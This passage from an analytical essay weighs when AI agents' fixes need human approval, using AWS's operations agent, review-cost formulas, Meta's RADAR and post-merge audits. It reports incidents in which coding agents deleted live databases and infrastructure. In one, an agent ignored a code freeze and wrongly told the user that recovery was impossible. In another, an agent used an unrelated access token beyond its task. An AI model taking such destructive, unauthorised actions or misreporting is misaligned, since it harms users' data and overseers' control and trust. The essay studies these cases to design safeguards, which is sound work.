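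Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested an AI agent on two deliberately broken networks. In one, the agent asked to add a missing route, Takayama approved, and the service recovered. In the other, the agent correctly planned to restore a deleted firewall rule, but the software blocked the change because AWS's list of supported operations didn't include it.

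Each approval gives the agent temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and target, so permission to add a route doesn't allow anything else. The agent also refuses to delete resources such as databases, even if the customer's settings allow it and a person approves. Someone who wants to delete a database has to use their own credentials. This refusal is a sensible precaution, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved many dangerous commands.

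For code changes, AWS describes a pipeline in which the operations agent passes its findings to the coding agent Kiro, which writes a patch and opens a pull request. A person's only role is to approve the pull request, which both accepts the patch and deploys it to customers.

The published evidence is limited. When AWS made its agent generally available, it reported that preview customers and partners had cut the time to resolve incidents by up to 75% and found the agent's diagnoses 94% accurate. One preview customer, Western Governors University, resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. The 75% is a best case, the university's time saving rests on an estimate, and AWS had a strong incentive to feature satisfied customers.

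These figures also date from before the agent could change anything. They measure how much faster people fix a system when software diagnoses the fault, so they can't show what happens when fixes are applied without approval. Even if the 94% is right, about 6 diagnoses in 100 are wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a wrong diagnosis only causes an unnecessary restart, but much less so if it leads the agent to rewrite customer records.

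### Three accidents on live systems

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries came back empty. The commands could affect live data because Replit used the same database for development, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized.

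Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but no software enforced it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent's instructions already required human approval before it went ahead. An approval step that the agent couldn't skip would probably have helped, because someone who has just ordered a freeze has good reason to refuse any change. Separate development and live databases would have been safer, since they protect the live data even if the user approves the wrong command. Replit introduced them after the accident, and its documentation now states that agent sessions connect to the development database.

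The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A team that lets an agent repair its systems should therefore know how to restore them without asking the agent.

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes an accident that happened in February 2026 while he was watching. Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create duplicates. He noticed, stopped it, and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

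Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old state file, which listed the whole live platform, to his new computer. The agent unpacked it and used it to replace the newer file, which listed only the duplicates. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev read the message, found it logical and let the agent continue. The command deleted the servers, the network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. AWS's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

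Another prompt asking whether to run "terraform destroy" would probably have changed nothing, because Grigorev already knew about the command and agreed with it. He didn't know which state file it would use. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for confirmation, but the agent ran it with automatic approval. Seeing the live database on that list might well have stopped him. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and a program restores one every night to check that it works.

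The third accident happened at Amazon in December 2025, and the company disputes its cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. By their account, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. The engineers didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

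Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

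The two accounts can both be largely right, because giving a tool too much access is a human mistake, and that mistake does more harm when the tool picks a drastic way to solve a small problem. Amazon hasn't explained publicly whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. Either way, a colleague asked to approve "delete and recreate" on a live system would probably have objected, and Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

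### Undoing a change instead of approving it

Some safeguards make a bad action easier to reverse when nobody stops it. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes an accident in April 2026 that shows why this matters. His company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor agent was working on the company's test system when it ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

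Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings.

A permission prompt might not have prevented the data loss. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a user who believed it belonged to the test system could easily have approved the command. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message.

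Railway already had another safeguard, a 48-hour period in which deleted volumes could be recovered, but it covered only deletions made on its website. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion. The delay requires little more than some extra storage, and it works even if nobody was watching when the agent acted, as long as somebody notices the deletion within two days.

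Gradual release works similarly for code. A team gives a new version to perhaps 5% of customers and compares their error rates and response times with everyone else's. If the numbers stay close, the team extends the release. If errors rise past a limit, software automatically returns those customers to the old version. Some teams also put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn it off without another deployment. AWS says its agent can check a team's flags during an incident and recommend how to contain the damage.

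This can replace some prior approval, because it tests the patch on real orders, including kinds that neither the tests nor a reviewer thought of. But it works much better for large services than for small ones. Suppose the wholesaler takes 2,000 orders a day and gives a new version to 5% of them, or 100 orders. If a bug affects a share *p* of orders, the chance that at least one of *n* orders triggers it is

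1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A bug that affects one order in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day. The wholesaler would need about 3,000 orders, or a month at this rate, for a 95% chance of seeing the bug once, and a single failure might not set off an alarm. If the wholesaler released the version to everyone after a first day without an alarm, the bug would spoil about two orders a day. A large online shop could process 3,000 orders in minutes.

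Automatic rollback also responds only to what the team measures. The "more than 99" patch gives some customers a discount they shouldn't have, but every order goes through and no error appears. The patch that deleted 400 customers' accounts might have looked fine all night, until the customers tried to log in. Rolling back would then stop further deletions but would not restore the deleted order histories. A fault that slowly corrupts data is worse, because by the time someone notices, recent backups may contain the same corruption.

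Security holes are just as hard to detect this way. A patch that accidentally removes a login check may lower the error rate, because nobody fails to log in anymore. The hole can then stay open for months before an attacker finds it. Automatic rollback can also undo a security fix. If the fix rejects suspicious requests that the old program accepted, the rollback system may count those rejections as errors and restore the vulnerable version.

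Changes to the structure of stored data can make rollback fail. Suppose an agent's patch splits each customer's address into separate street and city fields, then deletes the original. If the team returns to the previous version, the old code looks for a field that no longer exists. Careful teams add the new fields first, keep the old one up to date for a few weeks, and delete it only when they are sure they won't need to go back.

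Database toolmakers have begun to remove some of the most dangerous commands. Prisma, which makes tools for changing the structure of databases, left the reset command out of version 8 because coding agents kept wiping live databases. This should prevent some accidents, though an agent with the live database's password can still delete a table with one line of SQL.

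## Deciding which fixes can go through without approval

Approving a fix takes a person's time even when the fix is good, but skipping approval can let a bad fix through. For each kind of fix, a team can weigh that time against the harm that unapproved bad fixes would do, and require approval only where the harm is likely to outweigh the time.

### When review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a patch is wrong, and *C* the average cost of a wrong patch in use. If nobody reviews the patch, the expected cost is *pC*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of wrong patches reduces this to *p*(1 − *d*)*C*. But the review costs *r*, mostly in the reviewer's time, and the delay costs *w*, because users have to live with the bug for longer. Review before merging therefore pays when *p*(1 − *d*)*C* + *r* + *w* is less than *pC*, which simplifies to

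*p* × *d* × *C* > *r* + *w*.

The left side is the harm the team can expect a reviewer to prevent, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. The table gives three worked examples with invented figures.

| Fix | *p* | *d* | *C* | *r* + *w* | *p* × *d* × *C* | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.01 | 0.5 | $500 | $20 | $2.50 | No |
| Payments | 0.1 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $100 | $2,500 | Yes |
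| Vulnerability under attack | 0.1 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $5,100 | $1,000 | No |

The reviewer catches half of the wrong patches in each case, slightly more than the 43% that students recognized in Papotti and colleagues' study. In the third case, attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, and $5,000 of the $5,100 comes from the harm they do while the patch waits for approval.

The first two answers don't depend on precise figures. Reviewing formatting fixes would be worth the cost only if more than 8% of them were wrong, and reviewing payment fixes would be worth it unless fewer than 0.4% were wrong. The third answer depends heavily on the reviewer's speed. If the $5,000 is the cost of a full day's delay and builds up evenly, a reviewer who can finish within about four hours is worth waiting for.

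The team could also merge the security patch immediately and review it afterwards, which removes *w*. A wrong patch may do some damage before the review. But if the review still prevents half as much harm as an earlier one would have, it saves $500 for $100 of the reviewer's time.

The rule treats each review separately, although reviewers have limited attention. Suppose that after reading 50 formatting fixes, a tired reviewer catches 40% of wrong payment patches instead of 50%. The expected harm from the next payment fix rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $500, on top of the $1,000 that the formatting reviews cost. The rule also doesn't account for good patches that reviewers reject by mistake.

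Review also helps people learn about code they didn't write, a benefit the rule leaves out. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system that merges some changes without human review. They think Meta has lost little shared knowledge so far, because those changes differ from the ones people usually review, but they warn that the loss may grow as automation spreads.

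Rare disasters are harder to account for. Suppose that one wrong formatting fix in 1,000 causes a $5 million loss. That raises the average cost of a wrong fix from $500 to about $5,500, and the expected benefit of review from $2.50 to $27.50, which is more than the $20 a review costs. But such a loss would occur only once in 100,000 formatting fixes, so almost no team could estimate the risk from its own records. A team therefore has to consider the worst plausible result of a fix as well as what such fixes have usually cost.

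### How often people have to fix merged patches

The chance that a patch is wrong is hard to measure. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. They looked for fixes made within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model, checked against human judgments, to classify whether each fix corrected a mistake in the original pull request.

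In the period with data on both groups, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the agents' odds could be only slightly higher than people's or more than double.

Comparing the groups within the same projects and months rules out some explanations, such as agents working mostly in badly run projects. But developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the type or size of the change. Someone working without an agent might also correct a mistake before merging, while someone using an agent might merge quickly and ask it for another pull request later. The human group may include some unlabelled work by agents,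 which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

Some of the difference could also come from lighter review of the agents' pull requests rather than worse code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research that found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

For the cost rule, 3.68% is probably a low estimate of *p*. These patches had already passed whatever review they received, and the researchers could count only mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed within a month. A wholesaler's undeserved discount on orders of 99.5 kg could go unnoticed for years. On the other hand, the data come from late 2024 to mid-2025, and current agents are much better. The pull requests also include new features and other work, not only bug fixes. A team's own recent record would be a better guide than any of these percentages.

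When agents' work needed a follow-up fix, the same agent wrote it 69.6% of the time, and a person wrote it 27.4% of the time. The researchers recorded who opened the pull request containing the fix, so a person may have found the bug and handed it back to the agent. The figures still suggest that correcting a mistake often takes little of a person's time once somebody has found it, which lowers *C* for mistakes that do no lasting harm.

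Before merging, a team can check how many commits (saved sets of changes) a pull request contains. Among pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. A team could reasonably send a patch to a person if the agent needed many attempts to finish it.

### Long queues and unpatched flaws

One reason to automate more is the number of patches waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

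| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but others had probably stopped reading.

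Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers didn't open unusually many bug fixes after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the skipped human reviews would have caught few mistakes, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones. Any damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues couldn't check whether a later fix touched the same files, so their evidence on follow-up fixes is weaker than that of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

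Meta has a similar review queue. According to Adams and colleagues, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines in each change about doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

The cost of each review, *r*, rises when the queue is full. If a reviewer has spare time, *r* is little more than their pay for a few minutes. If the reviewer is overloaded, reading a formatting fix may leave no time to read a payment fix, so *r* should include the harm that reviewing the payment fix would have prevented. Avoiding that harm seems a better reason to auto-merge simple fixes than saving on reviewers' wages.

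Security flaws create another backlog. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 (12%). In May, it had reported 1,596 and knew of patches for 97, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled in just over five months, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent many reports to maintainers without an independent check, and others may have patches that Anthropic missed.

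Delay may also have become more dangerous. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations has almost doubled. SecureWorld's *Why Time Is Your Biggest Vulnerability in the AI Era* describes a 2026 report by the security company Synack, which found that attackers now need hours to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, instead of the days or weeks they often needed before. Synack has an interest in alarming its customers, but even a much smaller change would increase *w* for security patches.

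But auto-merge would remove only part of the delay. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the bottleneck is people's capacity to confirm flaws, report them, and design and release patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write the patches. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of that time finished patches spent waiting for approval. An agent that wrote good patches would help these maintainers even if they still approved every one.

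Companies that used Anthropic's security tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

### Sorting fixes by risk

A team can apply the cost rule by sorting fixes into tiers, with more checks for riskier ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends this instead of reviewing everything by hand or automating everything. A high-risk change might need several automatic checks, approval from the people who own the code, and a gradual release, while a documentation change might need very little checking.

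Meta's system, RADAR, is a detailed example. It handles changes by people as well as by software, but the rules for its AI agent's changes are the most relevant here. The agent works from standard instructions, each for one kind of task, such as removing unused code or repairing broken tests. A change must pass several checks before it can merge without human review:

1. It must not touch open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting controls.
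2. The kind of task must have a good record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge by.
3. A risk model, which predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, must place it among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% for tasks with an established record.
4. A language model must read the code and conclude, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, that every part of the change is of a safe type. Any sign of a logic error or a security hole sends the change to a person.

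At L4 on the autonomy scale, an approved change still waits for a set time before it merges, so that a person can reject it.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, which would have caused fewer incidents under almost any kind of review, so these figures don't measure how well its checks work compared with a person's. A fair test would randomly assign half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers instead.

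A footnote in the paper may be more informative about human review. Its wording is ambiguous, but it apparently says that experts examined all the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, *d* was close to zero for the mistakes that got through, and requiring approval would only have delayed Meta's fixes. The experts' judgment was Meta's own, made in hindsight.

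Meta also relaxed its risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and says safety didn't get worse. It doesn't give separate rates for the two limits, so readers can't check how close the new one is to being unsafe.

The main weakness of tiers is that a dangerous fix can look safe. The wholesaler's patch from "more than 100" to "more than 99" changes one number on one line, so a system that sorts fixes by size would treat it as trivial. A risk model trained on past incidents might not flag it either, because undercharging a few customers doesn't crash anything. Most companies also have too few incidents to train such a model. They would do better with blunt rules, such as requiring approval for any fix that affects prices, payments, logins or the deletion of data.

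### Giving reviewers less to read and more to go on

For fixes that still need approval, a team can try to lower *r* and raise *d*. An agent can keep its patch small and attach evidence, such as a test that fails before the patch and passes after it, or a list of inputs on which the old and new programs behave differently.

No known study has measured how this combination affects the share of wrong patches that reviewers catch. Shi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on one kind of attachment, a list of requirements for a correct fix. In their pilot study, agreement rose from 0.31 when people used their own lists to 0.66 when three new people judged the same patches with shared lists. However, the people who wrote the lists already knew the correct fixes, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

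Size is probably only part of the problem. In He and colleagues' study, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of lines.

The main weakness of evidence attached to a fix is that the agent may choose it, and tests it writes can repeat its own misunderstanding. It's safer for a separate program to produce the evidence, such as a tool that compares the old and new versions. Splitting a fix into small patches can also hide a mistake, because each patch can look fine when the mistake is in how they work together.

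### Agents that leave some bugs alone

An agent can also save reviewers' time by not offering patches that are likely to be wrong. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested two such filters at Google on 174 human-reported bugs. In the first, abstention, a model reads the bug report and estimates the chance that the repair agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt a repair.

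The second filter, validation, discards finished patches that fail existing tests. A model then describes what a correct fix would need, based on the bug report and the original code, and judges the remaining patches against that description. Unlike the judge in Shi and colleagues' experiment, this model works without a known correct fix, so it could be used on new bugs.

The researchers let the agent try to fix each bug 20 times and checked the patches with a hidden test. The last column below is the product of the two before it and shows roughly how many good patches reviewers would get if they saw one per bug.

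| Filters | Bugs left | Chance that a patch passes | Good patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Abstention, then patches the judge accepts | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Abstention, then the top quarter of patches by the judge's score | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Abstention, then the top tenth by score | 12 | 53% | 6 |

Without filters, a reviewer would read about nine patches to find a good one. With the strictest filters, the reviewer would read about two, but the team would get only 6 good patches instead of 20. The paper's percentages imply that abstention alone dropped about 30 of the 47 bugs that the agent fixed at least once in 20 attempts.

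Even the strictest setting leaves a 47% chance that a patch is wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong patches, review is worthwhile whenever a wrong patch would cost more than about four times as much as the review and the delay. In this experiment, abstention made human review more productive but was far from good enough to replace it. A current agent would start from a much higher success rate, so the filters might leave some groups of patches safe enough to merge automatically, but this experiment can't show that.

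Abstention's main weakness is its bias toward well-described bugs. The reports the filter accepted averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the rejected ones, and named more pieces of code. A customer who writes only "I was charged too much" may have found a serious bug that the agent could fix, but the filter would probably leave it for a person.

### A second model as first reader

A second model can read every patch before a person does, and how it judges them can greatly affect how many wrong ones it accepts. Cambronero and colleagues also tried a judge that read the full record of the repair agent's work without first writing down what a correct fix would need. It accepted 64% of the wrong patches, compared with 28% for the judge that used written requirements. The two judges saw different material, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference. The first judge may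 have been persuaded by the agent's account of its own work. Anthropic hides such explanations from the classifier in auto mode for this reason.

Validation helped more with some bugs than with others. For 198 crashes caused by missing values, the strictest setting raised the share of patches that people accepted from 38% to 62%. For data races, in which parts of a program interfere with each other by using the same memory at once, validation did no better than the test that came with the bug report. The researchers suspect that the judge accepted patches that stopped the interference by making other parts of the program wait too long.

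It is less clear that AI review helps the people who review afterwards. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but did not find any more of the serious defects. A long list of comments about names and spacing could easily distract a reviewer from an error such as a wrong price.

AI review may not shorten queues much either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on a survey at a multinational company and interviews with 24 developers there who had heavy review loads. Developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The tools may still have helped, because developers with the most to review had the most reason to adopt them.

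The main weakness of using a second model to review patches is that it may make the same mistakes as the first, unless it can test the patch on data new to both, such as last month's real orders. A second model is therefore safer for rejecting patches than for giving final approval, since a wrong rejection usually wastes only some of the team's time.

### Auditing fixes that have already merged

A team that merges some fixes automatically needs to know whether it has chosen the right ones. It could have a person review a random one in twenty of the merged fixes as carefully as if they were still waiting for approval. There are no known measurements of the effect of such audits.

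At Meta, a developer whose own change passes RADAR's checks can merge it at once and get a human review afterwards. Changes that also pass a stricter set of checks skip this review. The changes reviewed after merging are therefore not a random sample, and Adams and colleagues don't report what the reviews found.

The team can use audits to estimate *p* × *d* as the share of audited fixes in which a reviewer finds a mistake, so it doesn't have to guess either number. Under the cost rule, merging without approval is cheaper when this share is below (*r* + *w*)/*C*, which is 4% for formatting fixes and 0.2% for payment fixes in the invented examples. If *n* audits find no mistakes, the team can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. To justify auto-merging, it would need about 75 audits with no mistakes for formatting fixes and about 1,500 for payment fixes.

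A team that audits one in every twenty merged fixes needs 1,500 merged fixes to complete 75 audits. A large company might merge that many in a week, but a small one might never do so, and could instead audit every fix for the first few months. The team should also restart the count when it switches to a new model or gives the agent a new kind of task, because earlier audits are weak evidence of how the agent will perform after either change.

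Like any other reviewer, an auditor who has found nothing wrong in 70 patches may stop reading carefully. The team can test for this by including a few patches it knows are wrong in the audit list, much as Anthropic showed its testers dangerous commands. The team would never apply these patches to the real program, and it could use the share that the auditor catches to judge how much to trust a clean result.

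The main weakness of audits is that they happen after the fix is in use. They can reveal that a tier is too permissive before it does much more harm, but an audit of one fix in twenty has a 95% chance of missing a patch that deletes 400 customers' accounts.
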